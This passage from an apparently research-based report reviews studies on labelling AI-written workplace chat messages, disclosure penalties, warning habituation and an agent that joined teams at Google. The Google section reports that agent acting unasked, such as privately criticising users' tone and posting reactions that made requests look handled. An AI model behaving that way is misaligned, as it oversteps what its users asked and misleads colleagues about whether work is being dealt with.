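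Bo, Wan and Anderson's results are more encouraging. They asked 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. GPT-4o supplied advice, and the researchers chose at random whether each person saw good or bad advice on each question. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder that began "Remember to verify this information".

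On the logic questions, the reminder significantly raised the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed. People followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, so the improvement was not just the arithmetic effect in the invented case. On the jars, the reminder brought no such improvement, and people just gave the AI's advice less weight.

A likely reason is that people could check the AI's reasoning about a short argument by rereading the argument, but could not count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, a reminder to verify would be more useful when the agent's post links to the migration's test results than when it contains only the words "safe to run".

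The benefit was also limited, as people who saw the reminder did not give significantly more correct answers than those who saw the advice alone. Across all the groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the AI had given it. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, in a session that typically took about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep its effect over months of use.

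Telling people outright to be suspicious may be worse than doing nothing. The German research programme TRR 318 describes two experiments from Peters and Scharlau's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, in which participants classified geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse as the experiment went on. Telling them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it.

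A short lesson can have a similar drawback. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 students in their last year of school in Estonia. Nineteen read a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief introduction. All 36 then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

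Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they also ignored 36.8% of the right ones, compared with 19.1%, which was a significant difference. If those rates applied to the 90 right and 10 wrong posts in the invented case, the lesson would prevent less than one bad action and about 16 good ones.

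With only 36 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in overreliance. The researchers also removed each rejected recommendation from the remaining options, so a student who rejected a right answer could not return to it. By contrast, an engineer who doubts a post can look at the test results and then run the migration after all.

Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. Hesitation seems to have made them warier in general, without making them much better at spotting errors. The lesson did not make students take longer. It also did not raise their own ratings of how much they knew about ChatGPT's limitations, possibly because they already knew about them.

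Other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite two experiments that used short texts. In Morrill and Noetel's experiment, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In Chiang and Yin's, a text warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that teaching AI literacy improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Chiang and Yin's text has an advantage over a general disclaimer because it identified when the AI was likely to fail. A later section covers labels that do this, along with sources, uncertainty wording and forced checks.

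Engineers have more at stake than students solving puzzles, so they might be more careful, but that may not be enough to stop them from relying on wrong answers. In an experiment described by The Next Web, people could consult a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Paying them for correct answers raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, well below the 27% people achieved without AI.

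### What repetition does to a warning

In most of these experiments, people saw a label during a single session. Members of a release channel might see one on every post for years, and research on computer security suggests that they would notice the label less and less.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, describe how people become habituated to warnings. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. They unconsciously compare similar warnings with that model and respond less if they match. Attention partly recovers after a break because the model fades. A warning that looks different attracts attention again because it doesn't match the model.

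The researchers used brain scans and eye tracking to measure participants' attention to the warnings in a laboratory over a five-day working week. Attention fell during the week and only partly recovered between days. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert and colleagues, 2023) describes another brain-imaging study in which the response had already weakened the second time people saw a warning.

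Vance and colleagues then tested whether people's behaviour changed too. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three phone apps every weekday from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed what the app wanted permission to do. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. The students saw an average of nearly five warnings a day.

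At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing, for example with new colours or animations, refused 76%.

Some of the decline may have come from students concluding that the warnings didn't matter, since the apps were safe and ignoring a warning did no harm. But both groups had that experience, and the decline was much smaller in the group with changing warnings, so loss of attention probably explains a large part of the decline.

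Engineers may stop noticing an AI label sooner than a permission warning, because the label sits beside the message, never changes and requires no action. A permission warning interrupts the user, contains a different list each time and, in this experiment, came with a clear rule about what to do. But overlooking the label matters less on a post from "Migration Check", whose name already suggests an automated sender, than on one in the database lead's name.

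Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments showing that people who get used to ordinary notifications can become less responsive to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different kind of response to them, reduced this effect. Slack shows its "APP" badge beside routine messages from fixed scripts, so an AI label in the same small grey style might be easy to ignore from the first day.

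If the chat tool allows it, a company could vary the appearance of its labels, as Vance and colleagues did with their warnings. Engineers would probably keep noticing them for longer. But in the invented case, the labels on all 100 posts would still give the same information, so they wouldn't help engineers find the 10 wrong posts.

### External-sender tags in company email

Many companies mark every email from outside with a tag such as "[EXTERNAL]". Like an identity label, the tag shows where a message came from but not whether anything is wrong with it.

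*Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) reports a test of such tags at a large German university hospital. The researchers sent simulated phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away their passwords, to 7,044 staff accounts. They divided the accounts into groups of 587 that received different marks or protections, and counted how many people used a fake login page.

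| Mark on the phishing email | Share who used the fake login page | Reduction compared with no mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | – |
| External tag in the subject line | About 14% | 17% (not significant) |
| External tag in the sender field | About 13% | 24% (not significant) |
| External tag as a banner | About 8% | 53% |
| External tags in several places | About 7% | 58% |
| Explicit phishing warnings (three versions) | About 1–3% | 80–94% |

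The small tags, which look most like Slack's badge, made no reliable difference, but the banner roughly halved the number of people who fell for the email. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest this is because staff had no training in what the tag meant, while the banner gave them more context. If so, the tags may have failed even with people who saw them. But the banner was also harder to miss, and the experiment cannot show whether it worked better because people understood it or because they noticed it.

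Among administrative and IT staff, who are the most similar to a release team, even the banner's effect was not statistically significant. But each group included only about 100 of them, and the estimated reduction was as large as for the staff as a whole.

The explicit warnings worked best, but the researchers had written the phishing emails themselves, so they could put warnings on exactly those messages. Labels on an agent's posts can't be targeted this way, because nobody in the release channel knows in advance which 10 of the 100 posts are wrong.

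Every email in the experiment was dangerous, so the results do not show whether the banners also made staff ignore genuine messages from patients or suppliers. The experiment also did not include months of banners on harmless emails, so Tolsdorf and colleagues think their figures probably overstate the long-term effect. They are especially doubtful about external tags, which appear whether or not there is any sign of danger.

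Warnings on suspicious emails also worked in a longer study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021). Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months, during their normal work. The study found, however, that the training the company gave during the exercises did not make employees more resistant to phishing.

Some organizations reduce the number of tags instead of changing their wording. According to Stanford University IT's *Email Warning Tags*, the university's external tag appears only when the recipient has not corresponded with the sender before. A company could similarly label only an agent's first few posts to each new member of a channel. This would slow habituation, and it resembles the EU guidelines' approach, under which one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. But it would be risky for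 posts in a colleague's name, because readers could not tell which of the later, unlabelled posts the agent wrote.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospital software offers evidence from many years of daily use. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may show an alert about an allergy or a dangerous drug combination, which the doctor can override. Doctors and other clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017).

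People seem to be overriding warnings more often, at least for drug allergies. A systematic review, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, cites a study of two large American medical centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. According to the review, fatigue from one type of alert can also make doctors less responsive to others.

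Researchers disagree about whether alert fatigue is a form of overload, in which people receive more information than they have time to process, or comes from seeing the same kind of alert repeatedly. The difference would matter in a release channel. If engineers are overloaded, the agent should post less, and removing the labels would do little good. If they have grown used to the label, the company could keep the posts and show the label less often.

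Some evidence suggests that people pay less attention to alerts when they receive many of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study in British hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. But the study compared different nurses at one point in time, and busy wards may produce both more alerts and more tired nurses. It also relied partly on the nurses' own reports.

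False alarms add to the problem in a way that repetition alone does not. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, they can make overriding alerts a habit, so that doctors also miss the ones that could prevent harm. An identity label is accurate, since an AI did write the post. But if engineers treat it as a warning of errors, they will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten in the invented case, and they could form a similar habit of ignoring it, even when the post is wrong.

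However, high override rates are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because doctors often have good reasons to override an alert, such as the patient having taken the drug before without trouble. So *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, another systematic review, examined why doctors overrode alerts as well as how often. Like a single acceptance rate for an agent's posts, a single override rate doesn't separate justified decisions from mistakes. The rise between 2004 and 2013 could mean that doctors grew tired of alerts, or that the software produced more irrelevant ones.

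Alerts can also do a lot of good even if doctors dismiss most of them. The study of false-positive allergy alerts cites research linking decision support software to reductions of as much as 81% in medication errors among hospital inpatients. Doctors can benefit from a small share of the alerts because each one concerns a particular drug and patient, so they can judge whether it matters. If engineers ignored an identity label on 90 of the agent's posts and took it seriously on the other 10, the label wouldn't help them choose the right 10.

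## What does disclosure cost the sender, and how are unlabelled posts read?

When the database lead pastes an AI draft into the release channel, only the lead can tell colleagues where the text came from. If the lead does, the engineers may think less of the lead for using AI, even if they believe the message as much as before. This loss of trust or esteem is the disclosure penalty. Many experiments have found one, and interviews suggest that workers often keep quiet about using AI. If they do, labels will cover only some of the AI text in a channel, and readers will have to guess about the rest. Researchers have documented both the penalty and the silence among working people, but mostly through hypothetical scenarios and interviews rather than real messages. No study covered here shows how missing labels affect readers in a workplace channel.

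### Trust in people who disclose

In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published the largest set of experiments. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in every one when someone disclosed using AI, according to the university's account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These figures don't show how many clients would have gone elsewhere, because they measure only trust.

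Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell even with gentler disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output. A review-status label on a pasted draft, such as "Drafted with AI, checked by the database lead", gives the engineer more useful information than "AI-generated", but the lead would probably still lose some trust by adding it. Altay and Gilardi's readers did not penalize the use of AI when it had only polished a headline or written a first draft, but they were judging headlines rather than a person.

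Glessmer (2025), reviewing the article on a blog about teaching, reports that students trusted a professor who used AI for grading less than one who used a teaching assistant. The drop in trust was therefore not simply a reaction to someone delegating work.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people see the sender's conduct as less appropriate in its setting. In *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, a summary for the Mexican business school EGADE, they argue that people expect human skill and effort in this kind of work. Disclosing AI use draws attention to a departure from that norm, while someone who says nothing appears to have followed it. The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a company can't remove it just by making everyone disclose.

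A later paper, Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides legitimacy into typicality (whether the behaviour seems normal), commitment (whether the person is dedicated to the job) and authenticity (whether the work reflects the person's own judgement). They asked people to imagine a human resources manager who disclosed using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Those who objected called this unusual, "taking the easy route" or insincere. A separate experiment supported the idea that disclosure first makes the behaviour seem atypical, which then raises doubts about commitment and authenticity.

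For a message that tonight's migration is safe, commitment probably matters most, because the engineer needs to know whether the lead examined the migration. Doubting that the lead did so is reasonable if the lead pasted an AI draft without reading it, but unfair if the lead ran the tests first and used AI only to write up the result.

### Competence and effort

In four experiments with 4,439 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do judge them this way (*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*). In their earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), observers rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than those who got other help or none. The other help included help from colleagues and from other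 software, according to the Fuqua School of Business's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, so the penalty is specific to AI.

Studies differ on whether people who use AI themselves penalise disclosure less. In a hiring task, participants who didn't use AI hired AI users at a lower rate, which might suggest a smaller penalty in a team where everyone works with agents. Schilke and Reimann found that neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use reduced the loss of trust, though the loss was smaller among people who had a positive attitude to technology or thought AI was accurate.

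The evidence closest to a release team is in *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 1,026 engineers to review identical code and varied only what they told them about how it was produced. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The drop was larger for women and older workers, so mandatory disclosure could lower some colleagues' ratings more than others' for the same work.

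Labelling a message as AI-written can lower readers' opinion of the sender even if they trust the message just as much. A study by Rae, summarized by Akpinar and colleagues, found no difference in how much readers trusted the quality of labelled and unlabelled text, but readers saw creators labelled as using AI as less qualified and as having made less effort. So a company could test a label, find that readers still believed the messages as much as before, and still meet resistance from the staff who have to use it.

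The penalty may also affect what colleagues do. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) reports that coworkers saw people who worked with AI as dependent on it and gave them less help. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, cite research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project after the colleague disclosed using AI, even though the work was equally good.

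### When someone else reveals it

Trust falls further when a third party reveals the AI use than when the person admits it. Schilke told Ober that such exposure was the worst possible outcome for trust. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), a University of Arizona essay on the same experiments, concludes that being upfront may therefore be the better policy.

*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) found a similar trade-off with public health messages. In an experiment with 1,500 people, disclosing AI use at the start made the messages less credible and reduced the information people retained by 17%, but the institution kept its credibility. Revealing AI use afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source.

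Whether the sender keeps more trust by disclosing thus depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the database lead loses 10 points of trust by disclosing and 20 by being exposed. Hiding the AI's role then loses less trust on average if the chance of discovery is below 50%. For a single pasted draft, the chance is probably well below that, because readers are poor at recognizing AI text. It rises with every further draft, and one discovery may make colleagues doubt the earlier messages too.

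Slack's records can identify an agent that posts in the lead's name, but a company would need other evidence to identify text that someone copied from a chatbot. EGADE recommends using AI detectors to enforce mandatory disclosure, but Glessmer calls detectors questionable. A false positive could bring the harshest form of the penalty on someone who had not used AI.

### Does the penalty reach an agent's own account?

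Most of these experiments measured what people thought of a person or firm that had used AI. Their results do not transfer easily to "Migration Check", which posts from its own account. Nobody expects a person to have written its posts, so an "AI-generated" label does not suggest that anyone broke a norm or took a shortcut.

Schilke and Reimann, whom Glessmer quotes, draw a related distinction between algorithm aversion, a general scepticism towards software because it may make errors, and the loss of trust in a person who discloses using it. They conclude that people trust that person even less than an autonomous AI agent doing the same task, because it is unclear whether the person or the software did the work. People may still distrust the agent itself, as the experiments on sales calls and cooperation suggest, but an identity label on its account should do little to reduce trust in its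 human colleagues.

That may change when the label names a person. "AI agent, on behalf of [lead's name]" also shows colleagues that the lead delegated the message. They might consider this as ordinary as an automatic calendar reminder, or they might think the lead should have announced a risky change personally. We don't know which reaction is more common.

If the agent posts in the lead's name without a label, the lead faces no penalty until someone finds out. Discovery could hurt the lead more than if they had pasted in an AI draft, because colleagues would learn that the lead hadn't even sent the message. The experiments on exposure did not test this case.

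### Evidence that disclosure can help

Some readers trust a text more when they know how much AI contributed. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that in a study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers speculated about where an abstract came from when it had no disclosure, while a disclosure ended the suspicion and increased trust. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a language model more favourably than those written by either alone.

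The apparent conflict with Schilke and Reimann may come from different comparison groups. Akpinar and colleagues asked readers who received no disclosure to guess how much a language model had contributed, so those readers were already thinking about AI. In many of the other experiments, readers who heard nothing about AI had less reason to suspect it. Disclosure may therefore help when readers already suspect AI use and hurt otherwise. This explanation is tentative because the study of abstracts was small, and Schilke and Reimann reported a penalty even when people already knew that AI was involved.

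Other results also suggest that disclosure doesn't always hurt the sender. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that readers trusted news with a one-line AI disclosure about as much as news with no disclosure. Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about the human resources manager, who disclosed that she used AI to help decide who got a job, and 54 had no concerns about whether her disclosure was socially appropriate. Presumably, fewer people would be concerned by a disclosure that AI had tidied up a status update.

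The penalty may fade as AI use becomes normal. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that once everyone has AI tools, observers learn less about a colleague from whether he or she uses them, and that observers also respond to what AI-assisted work produces. Many workplaces may still be some way from that point. Gallup found in 2026 that 30% of US employees used AI in their role at least a few times a week, according to Chow and colleagues. Software teams are probably further along, which is a reason to repeat the engineers' code review study before relying on its 9% figure.

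### Visible AI use and asking for help

Openness might also benefit the person who uses AI. Chow and colleagues tested this with 248 American knowledge workers who used AI at work at least a few times a week. Most read ten short scenarios, eight of them involving AI, in which they had a presentation due that day. After each, they rated how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5.

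| Task in the scenario | Drop in willingness to seek help when using AI |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.41 |
| Getting feedback on the work | 0.26 |
| Getting reassurance about one's own view | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Searching for information | 0.12 (not significant) |
| All tasks | 0.24 |

The AI scenarios also varied whether the AI assisted or did the whole task, whether it knew the company's documents, and whether colleagues could see the conversation. Only visibility had a clear overall effect. Willingness to seek help was 0.31 points lower when people used AI privately than in a shared workspace. Together with the average drop of 0.24, this suggests that shared AI use lowered the score by only about 0.09 compared with no AI, and private use by about 0.39. These estimates are rough because the two results come from separate statistical models.

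Participants said their colleagues in a shared workspace would already have the context and could see that they had tried to solve the problem. One added that "they already know that I'm using AI", which suggests that part of the reluctance to ask came from having to disclose AI use.

A label would probably provide less of this benefit. In the experiment, colleagues could read the whole exchange, as they can when someone tags Claude in a Slack thread, while "AI-generated" shows neither the question asked nor the effort involved. Chow and colleagues also warn that a shared workspace can burden coworkers, who may have to read a long conversation before they can help.

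The experiment measured intentions, so it doesn't show whether people would actually ask for less help. Participants always read a scenario without AI first, and their scores fell as they went on, but only by about 0.009 points per scenario, too little to explain the main result. The concern for the release channel is that an engineer who has privately asked an agent about the migration may be less inclined to check with the lead.

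### Why people keep quiet

Many people who use AI disclose it only if someone asks. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers and found that this passive disclosure was the most common practice, described by 16. In surveys, freelancers and clients misjudged each other. Nearly two-thirds of workers (63.5%) believed that clients could usually recognize AI use from the work itself, and one took a client's silence as consent. Clients rated their own ability to do so at only 3.11 out of 5, and generally wanted workers to volunteer the information.

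The same misunderstanding could easily arise in a release channel. The database lead may say nothing, assuming everyone can see that an AI wrote the message, while the engineer takes the silence to mean that the lead wrote it. Freelancers have more to lose than most employees, since a client who loses confidence may not hire them again, but office workers hide AI use too. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) said, "I don't tend to tell people I use AI for my emails", and others would disclose to colleagues but not to clients.

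A company policy may not settle when to disclose AI use. In Hwang and colleagues' study, freelancers disclosed more readily when a client's policy encouraged AI, whereas clients wanted disclosure more when their policies discouraged it. Workers also tended to treat drafting emails as a minor use of AI, while clients thought it depended on who would read them. Under a rule to disclose "significant" AI use, the lead and the engineer could still disagree about a one-sentence message on which the whole migration depends. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) found some agreement among Microsoft employees that senders should state how much AI contributed, but no universal expectation.

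People are also selective about what they hide. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (*The Fabricated Front*, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had conducted with an AI interviewer. They used a language model to classify whether people allowed AI to obscure something about their work or resisted it. When effort, attention or uncertainty was at stake, people allowed it in 822 cases and resisted it in 50. When their own voice or their ability to stand behind the work was at stake, they allowed it in 464 cases and resisted it in 344. These are counts of what came up in conversation, so they do not show how often workers hide AI use.

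In the release channel, this suggests that the lead might rewrite an AI draft until it sounded personal and check it enough to defend it, but not mention how little time it took. Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that under universal disclosure rules, people would comply formally but continue the concealment. Their evidence makes this plausible, but they did not compare workplaces with and without such rules.

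Hiding AI use may also prolong the penalty for disclosing it. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a data analyst who had assumed only junior staff used AI was surprised to learn that the boss did too. Another worker avoided telling older colleagues, who looked down on AI use. If everyone hides AI use, it seems rarer than it is, and Schilke and Reimann's explanation of the penalty begins with AI use seeming atypical.

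### What readers make of a missing label

When only some posts carry a label, readers may draw conclusions from its absence. Pennycook and colleagues studied this with warnings on false news. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* explains that if fact-checkers mark some false stories and miss others, people become more inclined to believe the unmarked ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that this "implied truth effect" persists even when people are told how the labelling works.

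This inference is partly sensible. Suppose a channel has 100 posts, 60 written by people and 40 by AI, and 30 of the AI posts are labelled. People wrote 60 of the 70 unlabelled posts, so a missing label raises the chance that a person wrote the post from 60% to 86%. The engineer is wrong to treat a missing label as proof, or to assume that someone has checked a post because a person wrote it.

The ten posts missing labels may also be the ones where labels matter most. Hwang and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to conceal AI use in sensitive or high-stakes tasks. This suggests that a sender is more likely to conceal it in an assurance about a dangerous migration than in a lunch announcement.

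It is uncertain whether AI labels make unlabelled posts more believable (the "implied truth effect"), since "AI-generated" does not mean "false". In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels on AI-generated images made participants more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with human-made images. But Altay and Gilardi found no such effect from AI labels on headlines. Short text posts are more like headlines than images, so the evidence leans slightly against the effect in a release channel.

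Missing labels could instead make readers suspicious of everyone. The 2019 Airbnb experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests this, because readers lost trust only when they believed that some profiles were written by AI and others by humans. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon as a similarly mixed environment, where readers may suspect any book whose origin they cannot verify.

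Both effects can occur, depending on how complete readers think the labelling is. An engineer who believes every AI post is labelled has good reason to think people wrote the rest, while one who knows that colleagues often leave the label off has reason to wonder about every unlabelled post. Discovering a single unlabelled AI post could move a team from the first view to the second. This is an inference from experiments on news and rental profiles, none of which tested messages between colleagues.

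### Can people tell without a label?

Unlabelled AI text matters more when colleagues can't recognize it, and in live chat people seem to do little better than guess. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into three-member text chats to work on a creative, ethical or analytical task. Some groups had only human members, while others included one or two undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they weren't sure.

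| Actual teammate | Judged to be AI | Judged to be human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent (685 judgements) | 31.7% | 52.3% | 16.1% |
| Human (887 judgements) | 27.6% | 55.8% | 16.6% |

Participants called agents AI only slightly more often than they called humans AI, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Those who knew more about AI did no better. Participants looked for quick replies, fluent writing and a scripted manner, but these were only weakly related to who was an AI. The conversations did contain useful clues, because a classifier could separate the agents from the humans with high accuracy. But a classifier trained on one experiment's agents might do much worse on a company's own agents.

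Of the experiments here, this one most closely resembles a workplace channel with undisclosed agents, since people worked on a shared task in text. But the teammates were strangers who met once. Colleagues know more about each other, and one worker in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* claimed to recognize AI use from knowing what a person was capable of. The interviews did not test whether such guesses were right. An agent that can read the lead's old Slack messages may also be able to imitate them.

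Wrong guesses about who used AI can harm people who didn't. Participants in Yan and colleagues' experiment called a teammate an AI 462 times, and the teammate was human in 245 of those cases. Akpinar and colleagues found that readers' beliefs about AI involvement affected how they rated a text, even though they could not reliably identify it. So a lead who wrote the migration message unaided might lose credibility with an engineer who suspects a chatbot wrote it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* argues for labelling human-made content as well, but in a chat channel such a label would depend on the honesty of the same people who now don't disclose their AI use.

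## What have studies inside companies found?

Most of the experiments described so far involved strangers who dealt with an AI once. A few researchers have studied people who share real work with agents, or with colleagues who use AI. In a study at Google, all the participants knew that the new member of their team chat was an AI, but it still misled, distracted and unsettled some of them. Microsoft employees who described good practice with AI wrote far more often about checking the work than about disclosing that they had used AI. In an experiment with managers from many companies, calling an AI an "employee" weakened managers' checking only if their companies already listed agents on their organization charts.

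None of these studies compared labelled posts with unlabelled ones, so they can't show what effect labels have. They are better evidence of what else colleagues need to know once they know an AI wrote something.

### An agent that joined teams at Google

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental agent that joined more than 20 teams at the company. Over five months it wrote more than 11,000 responses. It could file bug reports, schedule meetings, summarize threads and comment on documents, and it did some of this without being asked. Its developers gave it its own account and told it to be friendly and sociable. Team members signed a consent agreement before it joined them, so they knew it was an AI.

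In June and July 2026, researchers who had not worked on the agent interviewed 17 of its users, 11 of them software engineers. They chose some people who liked the agent and some who didn't, so the number who held a view is weak evidence of how common it was among all users. The agent's developers co-authored the paper, but they saw only the findings and anonymized quotations.

The researchers did not vary how the agent was labeled. It always posted from its own account, and no comparison team had an agent that hid what it was or posted in a person's name. The problems users described therefore arose even though the agent was openly identified. The study can't show whether hiding its identity would have made those problems worse.

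The agent repeatedly had trouble with old information. It treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, and one user said it talked about outdated notes "like it's the law of the land". In another team, it mistook differences between versions of a document for errors and left so many comments that developers spent part of a morning dealing with them. In the release channel, "Migration Check" might say tonight's migration is safe based on a test plan that the team replaced last week. The engineer would know that an AI wrote the post, but not that the plan was out of date.

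Users also found it hard to judge when the agent would fail. It could be very good at finding bugs and very bad at social norms, which one user said is a rare combination in people. Another compared it to an intern who takes orders from nine people, and it could be unclear whose instructions a post reflected.

The agent could also make a request for help look as if someone had dealt with it. One user described a "bystander effect" in which colleagues stopped answering once the agent had reacted in a thread, because they assumed "someone is handling it". Another said people use emoji reactions to show they have seen or dealt with something, so the agent's reactions confused the team. Labeling the agent's messages may not prevent this confusion if its reactions are unlabeled.

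Qadri and colleagues recommend distinct visual markers for actions that an AI initiates in chat, along with separate permissions for agents and easier ways to undo what the agents do. Such markers could cover reactions and edits as well as messages, but the researchers did not test any.

### Knowing it is an AI and treating it as a person

Some users attributed feelings to the agent even though they knew it was an AI. An engineering lead told it to "stop talking" in a team-wide channel. It replied with a private message asking the lead to give such feedback in private. The lead shared a screenshot, and a colleague told the interviewers, "It has a feeling." Another team gave the agent a name and female pronouns, and one member said it had a "soul". Other users disliked the agent's friendly manner or rejected the idea of an AI teammate.

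The developers had told the agent to behave this way, and no team had an impersonal version, so the persona may explain much of the reaction. The persona matters for labels because one user trusted the agent more for seeming to understand the team socially. An identity label might make readers more careful while the chatty style of the same message makes them less careful. Avoiding human names and faces, as Slack advises, solves only part of this problem, since an agent called "Migration Check" can still joke and praise people.

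The agent also changed what people were willing to write. It sometimes messaged people privately about their tone, and one user felt they had to be "super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints. Some participants moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. One suspected that the whole team was using its chat less, though the researchers did not measure this.

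Openness about the agent may have contributed to this discomfort. According to Qadri and colleagues, the agent collected and stored data much as employees' existing email and chat systems did, but its active part in conversations and its teammate persona drew attention to surveillance. An identity label shows that an agent is present, but not what it reads, remembers or passes on. If engineers discussed their doubts about a migration in a private chat instead, the colleague on duty might never see those doubts.

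The agent was also useful. It recovered a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document. It also exposed a bug in a way that one user thought no human would have tried. Another user learned early on "not to trust it" and began ignoring it. Anyone who ignores the agent will also miss its good findings.

Of the studies in this reference, this one took place in the setting most like the release channel. But Google's staff are unusually keen to experiment with AI, the evidence is what people remembered and chose to tell an interviewer, and the study does not cover agents that post in a colleague's name.

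### What Microsoft employees expect from a sender

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* reports interviews with 22 Microsoft employees and a survey of 1,534 more, which ran in July and August 2026. The researchers invited 20,000 people and about one in ten responded, so people with strong views about AI may be overrepresented. The survey included an optional question about what respondents considered good and bad practice "when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches you".

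Three language models sorted the 991 usable answers into themes that the researchers had approved. One answer could fall under several themes.

| What the answer mentioned | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reading and checking AI work before sharing it | 63.6% |
| Understanding the work well enough to explain and answer for it | 21.8% |
| Leaving the reader to do work that the sender skipped | 18.9% |
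| Challenging the model's answer instead of accepting it | 16.6% |
| Saying that AI was used, and how much | 11.9% |
| Rejecting special disclosure, or treating failure to use AI as the lapse | 5.0% |
| Saying what had been checked | 4.8% |

These percentages show how many people mentioned each idea, not how many agreed with it. The 88.1% who did not mention disclosing AI use may have opposed it, taken it for granted or thought of something else first. The wording may also have lowered the 11.9% figure, because the question describes work that the reader already knows involved AI. If the researchers had asked, "Should colleagues say when they use AI?", far more people might have said yes. Likewise, the 4.8% figure is not evidence that few people would welcome a review-status label.

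The answers suggest that respondents think first of checking the work, and that many see this as the sender's job. Several explained why naming the tool was not enough. One asked senders to "be clear what & how much you validated", and another had received work with broken links and untested assumptions. Those who wanted disclosure said it helped them decide how closely to check the work. One compared disclosure to a colleague admitting that an answer came from Google.

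Some respondents also objected to notes that say "please verify". In their view, a sender who writes this is admitting that they haven't checked the work and is leaving that job to the reader, who then thinks less of the sender. One respondent described a colleague who used AI to summarize a document the respondent had written, then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct.

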